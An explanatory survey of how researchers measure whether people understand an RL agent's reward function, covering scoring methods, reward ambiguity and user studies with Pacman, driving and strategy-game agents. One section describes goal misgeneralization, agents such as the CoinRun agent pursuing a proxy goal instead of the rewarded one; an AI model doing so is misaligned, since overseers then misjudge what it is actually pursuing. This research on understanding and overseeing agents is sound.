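# Measuring whether people understand what an agent is optimising

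## Reward functions and what it means to understand one

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program or robot, the agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually settles on the actions that bring the highest total. The reward function is the rule that produces those numbers. It serves as the designer's statement of the task, such as driving a car or playing a video game. Developers also use reward functions when they tune language models with human feedback, as Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) point out in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*.

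People who live or work with an agent seldom see its reward function. They form an idea of what the agent is optimising by watching it act or by having the reward function explained to them. Reward understanding is how closely that idea matches the actual reward function. Researchers in robotics and in explainable AI (the field that tries to make automated decisions intelligible to people) have been measuring it since at least 2017. They disagree on what a person who understands a reward function should be able to do, and the same behaviour can fit many reward functions, so the right answer to a test is often unclear.

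### A delivery robot

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that carries a package across a grid to its destination. Some squares hold mud, and some maps have a charging station. The reward function counts three features, that is, three properties of the situation: whether the robot has crossed mud, whether it has recharged its battery, and whether it has taken a step. Each feature has a weight, the amount it adds or subtracts. The weights stand in the proportion −3 for mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for a step:

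reward = −3 × (mud crossed) + 3.5 × (battery recharged) − 1 × (step taken)

Each bracket equals 1 when the thing happens and 0 when it does not. A trajectory is one sequence of situations and actions, here one delivery from start to finish, and its total is the sum of the rewards along the way. (Many systems also discount, so that later rewards count for slightly less.)

Suppose the destination is six steps away and the direct route crosses one patch of mud. That route earns −6 for the steps and −3 for the mud, or −9 in all. A clean route takes eight steps and earns −8, so the robot takes it. If the clean route took ten steps, it would earn −10, and the robot would go through the mud. Someone who sent the robot through the mud when the clean route took eight steps would get one point less than the best route earns. This loss is called regret, and researchers base some of the scores they give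 people on it.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Deriving the policy from the weights requires comparing routes, so a person can know all three weights and still be wrong about where the robot will go. Conversely, someone who has watched the robot for a week may predict its route to the office door without knowing any of the weights.

### Why anyone measures it

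The most common reason for wanting people to understand an agent's reward function is so that they can anticipate what it will do. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, describe a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. Passengers who know that the car prioritises safety far above speed will expect the braking, but others may be frightened. Lee and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wants to know how much clutter will make it avoid part of the floor.

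People also need to understand a reward function to find its faults. An engineer who certifies a delivery robot has to judge whether it balances speed and safety sensibly on every kind of ground, and the reward function may be wrong. Booth's MIT thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), found that experts often write reward functions that fail to encode what they intended, even in a trivial setting. These faults are also hard to spot by reading the function. In a user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners worked with the reward function alone, with an added score for how well it matched the preferences it was meant to capture, or with that score and a picture of the trajectories. About 64% liked the function alone least, and 91% said that the additions improved their understanding. One participant said that checking every trajectory on paper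 "could be very hard and time-consuming". But the function alone is enough for some specialists. Three participants made no mistakes with it and spent less time on it than on the version with both additions.

People also need to understand what an agent values while it is still learning. In the setting researchers call value alignment, only the person knows what the task should reward, and the agent infers it through interaction. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, observe that a good teacher would choose actions to suit whatever the agent still has wrong. To do this, the teacher must track the agent's current guess, which may be more than people can manage unaided. *Here's What I've Learned*, a paper on robots that learn by asking questions, describes how a teacher can misjudge that guess. A robot that puts away dishes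 has learned where each dish goes but not how high to carry it. Its questions therefore compare high and low trajectories, some of which happen to end at the wrong stack, and the person watching concludes that the robot is still confused about where dishes go.

Sanneman and Shah's remedy is to have the agent report its current reward function back to the person, so that information flows both ways. Their paper *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023) is named after this arrangement, and Sanneman's MIT thesis of the same name (2023) develops it at length. Reporting only helps if the person understands the report. If the delivery robot has so far learned a mud weight of −1, its owner has to notice that this is too weak before deciding to demonstrate a detour.

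### Telling and showing

A reward explanation is anything a person sees or hears in order to learn the reward function. Sanneman and Shah sort these explanations into two families. The first gives features and their weights, either as a full list, a subset of the most important ones, or a few broader concepts, such as "rough ground" in place of mud, gravel and long grass. The second shows behaviour, and includes the best trajectory and perhaps the worst, summaries of the moments when a wrong action would reduce the reward most, and displays of how much each feature contributes to an action's value.

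A full list of weights leaves nothing out, but a long one is hard to keep in mind, and the features inside a neural network may mean nothing to a human reader. Even with a short, clear list, the person still has to work out what the agent would do. Demonstrations reduce that work, but they show only the preferences that affect behaviour in the situation shown. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car alone on a highway. It stays in its lane at the speed limit however it trades off speed against distance from other cars, so a passenger could watch it for an hour and learn nothing about that trade-off. Combining weights and demonstrations may work better than using either alone. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sukkerd and colleagues, which suggests that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numbers.

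### What a person should be able to do

Huang and colleagues treat understanding a reward function as being able to anticipate the agent's behaviour. A qualitative grasp of the trade-offs is enough, even if it stays implicit. Users do not have to "write down the equation", or even assign the correct reward to a given action. By this standard, the owner of the delivery robot understands its reward function if they can predict, on maps they have never seen, where the robot will go round the mud and where it will drive through it.

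Sanneman and Shah propose a suite of four tests. In the first two, people describe the function's factors and their importance in their own words, or pick the real features out of a longer list and give them weights. In the other two, they choose the best of several trajectories or carry out the task as the agent ideally would, which is known as a best demonstration. The suite thus covers both feature understanding, which is knowing which features the function rewards and how they rank, and policy understanding, which is knowing what behaviour the function leads to. Sanneman's thesis later reported a statistical analysis in which the measures divided into a feature component and a policy component.

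One argument for requiring feature understanding even from someone who predicts well is that prediction can succeed for shallow reasons. An owner who has watched the robot only on maps with nothing but mud may have learned just that it takes short detours and not long ones. If a charging station lies behind a patch of mud, on a route no longer than the clean one, the robot crosses the mud because the station's reward of 3.5 exceeds the mud's penalty of 3. Someone who knows the weights can work this out, but the rule about detours doesn't help. A second argument is that an engineer who wants to change the robot's behaviour has to know which weight to change.

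The argument for Huang's side is that stating weights is a separate skill that a passenger does not need. Lee and colleagues add that people may find it hard to work out the best behaviour from a numerical function, particularly when it has many features or when a feature is hard to define, such as "aggressiveness" in driving. A person could therefore pass a test of weights and still be regularly surprised by the robot. Much of this disagreement seems to be resolved by specifying what the person needs the understanding for. Even so, a high score on one kind of test is not, by itself, evidence of the ability that the other kind measures.

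The concept of situation awareness, from aviation research, offers a way to order these demands. It means a person's grasp of what is going on around them, and psychologists first took it up when automation entered the cockpit. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) apply these levels to AI systems as knowing what the system did, why, and what it will do next or would do in a similar case.

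For the delivery robot, perception is noticing that it left the direct route and took two extra steps. Comprehension is seeing that it did this because its reward function penalises mud more than two extra steps. Projection is expecting it to cross the mud when the detour would take four extra steps. SAFE-AI places rewards at the level of comprehension, so questions about features and weights belong there, and a best demonstration belongs with projection. Huang's standard is projection, and it leaves any comprehension this requires implicit.

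### More than one right answer

A question about weights has more than one right answer, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the robot's choices. A person who gives the weights as −6, +7 and −2 is as right as one who gives −3, +3.5 and −1. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so Lee and colleagues scale each vector of weights to length 1 before comparing them. Scoring only the order of the weights, as Sanneman and Shah do, also removes the problem of scale.

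Other changes are less obvious. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the ways in which a reward function can change while some result of it, such as the best policy, stays put. The best known is potential shaping. Attach a number Φ to every situation, with zero at the end of the task, and define a new function

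R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before the action a, s′ the situation after it, and γ the discount. For the delivery robot, let Φ be minus the distance to the destination and ignore discounting. The new function then pays one point for every step nearer and takes one away for every step back. Over a whole delivery these payments always add up to the starting distance, whichever way the robot went, so they cannot favour one route over another.

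The first map, with its six-step muddy route and its eight-step clean one, gives these totals:

| Reward function | Through the mud | Way round | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −9 | −8 | Way round |
| All weights doubled | −18 | −16 | Way round |
| One point added per step nearer, one removed per step back | −3 | −2 | Way round |
| Mud at −2.5 instead of −3 | −8.5 | −8 | Way round |
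| Two points added for every step | +3 | +8 | Way round, or longer still |

The constant shift in the last row can change which behaviour is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a constant shift as adding the same constant to every reward. The shift is harmless in a task that never ends, because every trajectory gains equally. But a delivery ends when the robot arrives, so if the shift makes each step earn a point, the robot does best by never arriving.

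The row for progress towards the destination matters more for testing. Someone who says that the robot "gets points for getting closer" has named a feature that the designer never wrote down, but the function they have in mind produces the right behaviour on every map. Their answer would fail a test of features and pass a test of behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues also work out how much an observer could learn about a reward function from different kinds of evidence, given unlimited data. The trajectories of an optimal agent are more ambiguous than almost any other source they study, and no observer could recover the exact function from them. If a test shows people only optimal behaviour and then asks for precise weights, some of their error will be due to the ambiguity of the evidence.

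Skalse and colleagues regard the ambiguity as unproblematic when every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same outcome in the application at hand. It can cause errors when the setting changes. A person who thinks a patch of mud counts as 2.5 steps will predict the robot correctly on every map that offers one patch of mud or a detour of two or four steps. But suppose the direct route has three patches and the clean route takes eight extra steps. The mud counts as 7.5 steps by the person's estimate and 9 under the robot's reward function, so the person expects the robot to go through the mud, but it goes round. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, for rewards that depend on where an action takes the agent, evidence from one environment can leave the reward of those actions completely undetermined in a new environment that responds differently to them. Predicting the robot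 correctly on familiar maps is therefore weak evidence that a person will predict it correctly on unfamiliar ones.

### What the agent was rewarded for and what it pursues

In the examples so far, the agent optimises its reward function. Lee's robot and Huang's car do this because a program computes the best trajectory for the chosen weights. An agent that learns by trial and error can end up pursuing a different goal from the one its reward function specifies.

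The standard example comes from Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, dodges enemies and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect coins wherever they were. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the failure to proxy goals, which lead to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example in *Measuring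 Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* to show that a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

A larger experiment suggests that such goals have some order to them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Some were trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour did, although the reward favoured neither. Agents trained in two stages also kept pursuing features of their first goal after these stopped being rewarded, which somebody who knew only the current reward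 function would have missed.

Turner generalises this point in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward reinforces certain habits of computation during training, and that there is no reason to assume the finished agent values the reward itself. Even if he is only partly right, this is a problem for anyone writing a test, because the answer key could be based on either the reward function or the agent. If a test on CoinRun is marked against the reward function, a viewer who has read the function can pass by answering "the coin", although that answer will be wrong about the agent as soon as the coin moves. The same test would fail a viewer who has watched the agent skip the coin and says that it is trying to reach the right-hand end.

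## Asking people what the agent values and how much

The most direct way to find out whether people know an agent's reward function is to ask them. The owner of the delivery robot could describe the robot's goal in their own words, pick the features it values from a list, rank them, say which of two matters more, or put a number on each. These questions differ in how much they reveal about the correct answer and in how researchers score the responses.

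### In their own words

An open question doesn't give people an answer to copy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked an open question to 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a small strategy game the researchers had built. The agent controlled a tank and had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to its friends or its own tank.

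Participants predicted each attack and then saw what the agent did. A control group saw nothing else. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group instead saw reward bars, which show how many points of each type the agent expects from each possible attack. A fourth group saw both. At the end, everyone described the agent's approach in a few sentences.

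Researchers score descriptions like these by coding them, which means marking each answer for the presence of certain ideas. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same study, describes the marking scheme. Answers earned 25% for each of four basic ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They earned a little extra for finer points, such as noticing that the agent takes its future score into account, and lost a little for mistakes, such as saying that the agent tried to preserve its own health.

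People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Scores also differed significantly between everyone who had seen reward bars and everyone who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

The two explanations also led people to notice different things. Of the 46 participants who said that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight who spotted a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen reward bars. The estimates included heavy penalties for harming friends even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Saliency maps seem to have helped more with noticing the agent's habit of making suicidal attacks when its health was low. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned a change in its behaviour near death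 had seen saliency maps. A questionnaire written in advance could easily have left out both the flaw and the habit, which is a good reason to ask an open question first.

It is less clear how well participants' scores measure their understanding of the reward. Any agent trained by reinforcement learning is meant to maximise its score, and the bars were labelled as predictions of score, so some of the bars' advantage may come from the wording of the labels. The agent's reward function had six parts, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A participant could earn full marks without saying how any of these compared in size.

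The results also depend on who codes the answers. Two researchers, one of whom had helped design the agent, coded a fifth of the answers and agreed on 90.2% of their codes. One of them then coded the rest alone. That level of agreement is good, but two people can consistently apply the same doubtful rule. For example, one participant correctly predicted a difficult attack by reasoning that the agent would choose a target that let it "maintain its HP" (health points), but under the marking scheme, much the same idea counted as a mistake.

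The participants' predictions give another reason for caution. At several of the 14 decision points, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three others, the control group predicted best and the people with both explanations predicted worst, even though they could best describe the agent at the end of the session. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the people with both had too much information to process.

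An open question also assumes that people have words for the features. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give the example of a robot whose reward function includes its path length and the integral of its squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A passenger is more likely to say that the robot "likes a smooth ride", and the coder then has to decide whether that counts as naming the jerk feature. If a feature means nothing to people, they can't report it, even if they observe the robot perfectly.

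### Picking features from a list

A list spares people the search for words. In Sanneman and Shah's version, the researcher mixes the real features with decoys, and the score is the overlap between the person's choices and the real features, divided by their union:

score = (real features picked) ÷ (all real features + decoys picked)

For the delivery robot, the list might include the three things it values, mud, recharging and steps, and three decoys, turns, distance from walls and package weight. Someone who picks only mud and steps scores 2/3. Adding turns lowers the score to 2/4, because the decoy enlarges the union. Ticking all six boxes also scores 0.5 (3/6), which is more than the average of 0.35 from tossing a coin for each box. Without decoys, ticking everything would earn a perfect score.

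People may guess the answer from the list itself. An owner who has never seen the robot visit a charging station may still tick "recharging" because it seems like something a robot would need to do. Decoys guard against this only if they are as plausible as the real features, so "the weight of the package" may be a better decoy than "the colour of the walls". One simple check is to give the list to people who have never seen the agent. If they score nearly as well as people who have, the test mostly measures common sense.

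In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used a list to test a new kind of explanation. They trained three agents to play Pacman, in which the player eats pills in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating one of the few power pills turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. One agent learned from the game's usual rewards, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another received positive rewards only for eating power pills, and the third received a small reward for each step it survived.

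Participants saw five moments from each agent's play and the action it chose in each. Some also saw a counterfactual image for each moment, an altered version of the screen meant to show what would have to change for the agent to act differently. For example, if the agent takes a detour to a pill, but the altered screen shows it going straight there when a ghost is removed, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour. Participants then picked up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point if they picked the right object and no wrong one. Picking Pacman didn't affect the score, because every agent relies on knowing where Pacman is.

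| Explanation | Participants | Mean score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.80 |
| Images from an older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Images from the new method | 23 | 1.65 |

Someone who picked one object other than Pacman at random for each agent would average 0.6. People without an explanation did little better, while those with the new images got just over half the answers right. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.001), as was the difference between the two kinds of image (p = 0.038).

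This happened even though many of the images were wrong. When the researchers fed the new method's images back to the three agents, only 46% to 59% of the images produced the intended change of action. Perhaps people needed only a rough hint about which objects to look at. The comparison with the control group may also be slightly too favourable, because the researchers excluded participants who had not looked at any of the counterfactual images but could not use this rule to exclude equally inattentive people from the control group.

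The wording of the question also matters. For the agent rewarded for each step it survived, the correct answer was "ghosts", because the agent spent its time avoiding them. Survival was not on the list, so even a participant who knew the reward function exactly would have had to work out which object it made important. That inference is closer to policy understanding than to feature understanding.

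Higher scores on the list did not help people choose an agent for a job. Huber and colleagues also asked participants which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer, and found no significant differences between the groups. They suggest that this choice requires knowledge of the game as well as of the agent. People often assume that an agent that lives longer will collect more points, but one that takes risks to chase blue ghosts can score more.

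### Ranking the features

A person may know every feature and still not know which ones matter most. Sanneman and colleagues test this by asking people to rank the features, then breaking the ranking into pairs. If W_H is the set of pairwise comparisons in the person's ranking and W_GT the set in the agent's reward function (GT stands for ground truth), the score is

feature ranking = |W_H ∩ W_GT| ÷ |W_H ∪ W_GT|

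which is again overlap divided by union. The comparisons concern the magnitude of the weights. The delivery robot's weights are 3.5 for recharging, 3 for mud and 1 for a step once the minus signs are gone, so the correct pairs are recharging above mud, recharging above steps, and mud above steps.

Suppose the owner swaps the top two and puts mud above recharging. Two pairs still match. The union holds four, because it includes the owner's wrong pair as well as the correct pair that it replaced. The score drops from 1 to 2/4. The six possible rankings score as follows:

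| Person's ranking | Correct pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recharging, mud, steps | 3 | 1 |
| Mud, recharging, steps | 2 | 0.5 |
| Recharging, steps, mud | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mud, steps, recharging | 1 | 0.2 |
| Steps, recharging, mud | 1 | 0.2 |
| Steps, mud, recharging | 0 | 0 |

Someone who ranks three features at random scores 0.4 on average, so a score of 0.5 is weak evidence that a person knows anything. The chance level falls as the number of features grows, from 0.5 for two to 0.4 for three and about 0.37 for four, and it approaches a third for long lists. This matters for any comparison between simple and complex reward functions. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that people understood reward functions less well, and had a higher workload, when the functions had more features. The finding is plausible, but if a study like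 this relies on rankings, a small part of the drop will come from the lower chance level.

The more serious problem is that ranking by size ignores minus signs. An owner who thinks the robot likes mud, and gives it a weight of +3, still ranks the features correctly by size and scores 1. On the map where going round the mud takes two extra steps, this owner expects the robot to go through it, but the robot goes round. Ranking the signed weights would catch this mistake, since steps (−1) should rank above mud (−3). But an owner who thought the robot liked all three features could still put them in the right signed order. It is safer to ask, for each feature, whether the agent seeks or avoids it.

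A ranking also leaves out how far apart the weights are. Swapping recharging and mud, whose weights differ by only half a point, lowers the owner's score as much as swapping mud and steps, although an owner who thinks a step is worse than mud will expect the robot never to make a detour. An owner who thinks the weight of mud is −1.5 has the right order and scores 1, but is still wrong about what the robot will do on the same map.

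Ranking scores vary with the quality of an explanation. Sanneman and colleagues recruited 51 people for an experiment and analysed the answers of 45. The experiment used a five-by-five grid in which every square carried a reward between −1 and +1. Each explanation was a heat map that merged squares into regions and gave each region a single value. Coarse or badly chosen regions increased the distortion, the average squared error someone would make in predicting a square's reward from its region's value. As distortion rose, ranking scores fell, with a correlation of −0.83 on a grid with random rewards and −0.97 on a grid where rewards declined smoothly from one square.

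The best-demonstration score, based on the route a person draws, also fell, but less steadily (−0.68 and −0.63). In another experiment, with rewards attached to colours, only the ranking score still correlated with distortion. People can more or less read a ranking off a heat map, but drawing a route takes some planning. The strong correlations therefore show that the ranking score detects what an explanation contains, but they are weaker evidence of what a person could do with it.

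### Comparing two features at a time

Researchers can ask which of two features the agent values more, instead of asking for a full ranking. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used this question to evaluate a method called COViz. The agents drove a simulated car on a motorway and earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. One agent received 8 for the right-hand lane, 3 for a lane change and 1 for speed, while the other agents' rewards ranked the same features in a different order.

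COViz shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. At a chosen moment, the program makes the car take its second-best action, lets it drive as usual for the next seven steps, and plays this alternative alongside what the car actually did. If the real car moves to the right while the alternative speeds up, the viewer can infer something about how the agent weighs moving right against speeding up. The researchers compared these videos with reward bars like those in Anderson's study, and with both together.

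The first study recruited 147 people and kept 115 after exclusions. Each participant saw one kind of explanation for all three agents, with four driving scenes per agent. The second study recruited 50 people, kept 49, and showed each of them all three kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct comparisons, first study | Correct comparisons, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes only | 0.31 | not included |
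| COViz videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination beat each of its parts in both studies (p < 0.001), although participants in the second study always got it last, after they had already had some practice. The first study didn't have this problem, and its result was almost the same. Just over half of the participants in the second study ranked the combination as their least favourite.

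The lower scores are harder to interpret. Amitai and colleagues describe the videos and the bars as better than random, but their paper doesn't give a chance level. If participants chose between two answers, guessing would give 0.5, and people with only one kind of explanation did worse than that. If there was a third option, such as "equally", chance would be about 0.33, and the 0.31 for driving scenes alone would be about what people who learned nothing would score. The advantage of combining the explanations holds in both cases, but neither case supports the claim that each explanation works by itself.

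Scores also depended on which scenes people watched. In another experiment, with scenes sampled from the agent's ordinary driving, all the explanations helped when the scenes were informative, but only the combination did better than chance when they were not.

"Cares about more" is also imprecise, because the item an agent pursues most may not be the one with the highest reward. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had earlier asked participants to identify the priorities of driving and Pacman agents. One Pacman agent received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it still concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them. Before running the study, the researchers determined what each agent preferred by watching several full games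 and inspecting its estimates.

So the answer key for that agent had normal pills at the top, although each one was worth the least. For Huber's agent trained on the game's usual rewards, which are also highest for blue ghosts, the correct answer was "blue ghosts". A participant who answered from the reward functions would be right about Huber's agent but wrong about Septon's. The delivery robot has the same ambiguity. Mud has three times the weight of a step, but a clean delivery in eight steps loses 8 points to steps and none to mud. The question should specify whether participants are to judge one instance of each feature or the agent's behaviour as a whole.

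Scores from these studies are also hard to compare. Huber and colleagues compared their participants' results with the 60% of the maximum score that people achieved with reward bars in Septon's study, but the two tests used different questions and have different chance levels. The same answers can also produce different scores. An owner who swaps mud and recharging gets two of three comparisons right, which is 0.67 by Amitai's method and 0.5 by Sanneman's formula.

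### Putting numbers on the weights

Asking for numerical weights recovers the signs and the distances that a ranking loses. It also raises the question of how to measure the gap between two sets of numbers. The usual answer is to treat each set as an arrow, with one dimension per feature, and measure the angle between the arrows. If w is the agent's weights and w′ the person's, then

alignment = (w · w′) ÷ (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

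where w · w′ multiplies the weights feature by feature and adds up the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of the arrow. Alignment is the cosine of the angle. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it doesn't change if the person doubles every weight.

A small angle does not guarantee the right behaviour. Imagine three owners of the delivery robot:

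| | Mud | Recharging | Step | Angle from the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | −3 | +3.5 | −1 | 0° |
| Ana | −2.5 | +3.5 | −1 | 5° |
| Ben | −3.3 | +3.2 | −1 | 5° |
| Cara | −3 | +20 | −1 | 33° |

Ana's and Ben's answers are equally close to the robot's true values. On the map with a charging station behind a patch of mud, Ana correctly expects the robot to cross the mud. Ben expects it to avoid the mud, because he thinks the penalty for mud is slightly larger than the reward for recharging. Cara is very wrong about how much the robot values recharging, but she will predict its behaviour perfectly on any map without a charging station.

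Wilde and Alonso-Mora show that the alignment between estimated and true weights does not determine how much reward is lost by following the estimate. They study robots that learn a user's weights, but the mathematics is the same when a person learns a robot's. In their example, path length and jerk have equal true weights of 0.5. One estimate puts them at 0.4 and 0.6, another at 0.6 and 0.4, and both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. In one setting, following the first estimate loses 0.08 points of reward and following the second loses 0.52. When the destination changes, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for any alignment short of 1.

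Their simulations suggest that such cases are common. They drew random weights for three tasks (steering around people, driving on a road and serving drinks) and compared each estimate's alignment with the reward it would earn. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45, and in individual cases it ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. For some users, estimates with an alignment of around 0.95 led to routes that earned less than a quarter of the best score. The relationship is uneven because behaviour often changes in jumps. A planner returns the same route for a range of weights, then switches to the other side of an obstacle when one weight passes a threshold.

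Another limitation of angles is that both sets of weights must refer to the same features. They can't be used for the owner who thinks the robot also gets a point for every step nearer to its destination, even though this owner predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly. To compare reward functions that differ in this way, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021). Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that EPIC is also practical because it avoids the heavy computation that finding a policy can require.

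EPIC works in two steps. The first removes differences due to potential shaping, such as those extra points for getting closer. Let m(s) be the average reward for a move that starts in situation s, with the action and the next situation drawn at random, and let M be the average of m over all situations. The standardised reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Any shaping term in R cancels against the same term in the averages. The second step takes a large sample of moves, computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions, and converts it into a distance:

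distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling every weight leaves the correlation at 1, so the distance is 0. It is also 0 for the owner who believes in the extra points.

EPIC can still miss mistakes about what the delivery robot values. The standardisation also removes any constant added to every reward. Adding two points to each step would make the robot do best by never arriving. EPIC would still put the distance at 0 unless the sample also covered the time after a delivery, when the extra points stop. The choice of sample also affects how much other mistakes count. If charging stations rarely appear in it, Cara's 20 points for recharging will barely change the distance.

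The measure also needs a complete reward function from each side, with a number for every possible move. A program that has learned a reward function can supply one, but a person cannot, so a researcher would have to build it from the features and weights the person gave. The result would depend on the same list and wording as before.

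## Asking people to pick the agent's goal

In goal identification, the researcher writes several complete reward functions in advance, sums up each in a short phrase, and asks people which one the agent is optimising. Each answer is either right or wrong, so nobody has to code it. This avoids building a reward function from a person's answers one feature and one weight at a time, which is laborious and gives a result that depends on how the researcher words each question.

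### How the test works

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe the procedure in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. A researcher writes several non-overlapping reward functions for one environment and trains a separate agent on each. The researcher then picks one agent, shows a person a situation and an explanation of what the agent does in it, and asks which of the listed goals the agent has. The correct answer is the goal that agent was trained on. With four goals on the list, someone who guesses will be right about a quarter of the time.

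Their example is a small grid world in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons. A person sees an explanation of one soldier's behaviour and picks the soldier's goal from options such as protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, and dying as soon as possible.

The more common test asks people to predict an agent's next action. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, so someone can predict dozens of them without recognising the goal. Goal identification tests whether people understand the agent's behaviour as a whole. It takes more work to prepare, because each goal on the list needs its own trained agent, and it can't be used to evaluate explanations that state the goal outright. This excludes some useful explanations. An engineer would learn more from "the agent will soon eat a dot" than from "the agent expects a reward of 1", but the first comes close to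 stating the goal.

### A survey with Ms. Pacman

Gyevnar and Towers described the test without running it. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tried it on 100 people whom they recruited online (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with its own reward function:

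| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each energy pill, +1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The survey compared four kinds of explanation. One was a video of what the agent had done after a similar moment in earlier play. Another was a forecast, which charted the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps and summarised them in a sentence. The other two, a sentence naming the action and a saliency map, dealt only with the agent's next move.

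Everyone saw all four kinds in random order and answered four questions on each, 16 in total. The questions came from 20 game situations, with every combination of situation, agent and explanation going to five people. This produced 1,600 answers, about 100 for each goal under each explanation. The middle columns of this table give the number of correct answers for each goal:

| Explanation | Eat dots | Pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
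|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. Someone who guesses four times has a 68% chance of getting at least one answer right and a 5% chance of getting three or more. Of the 100 participants, 72 got at least one right from the next action and 8 got three or more. From the saliency map, 67 got at least one right and 5 got three or more. Both results are roughly what guessing would produce. With the video, 91 got at least one right and 44 got three or more. Even so, the most successful participant answered only nine of the 16 questions correctly.

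In a doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) reports the same survey at greater length and looks for anything that might distinguish participants who did well from those who did badly. People who knew the game well got 34.6% of the questions right, compared with 35.6% for people who had played it once or twice. Participants also didn't seem to improve with practice, which is unsurprising because the survey didn't show them whether their answers were right. Accuracy was 31.7% on the first question and 30.7% on the last, although the time people spent on a question fell by about half.

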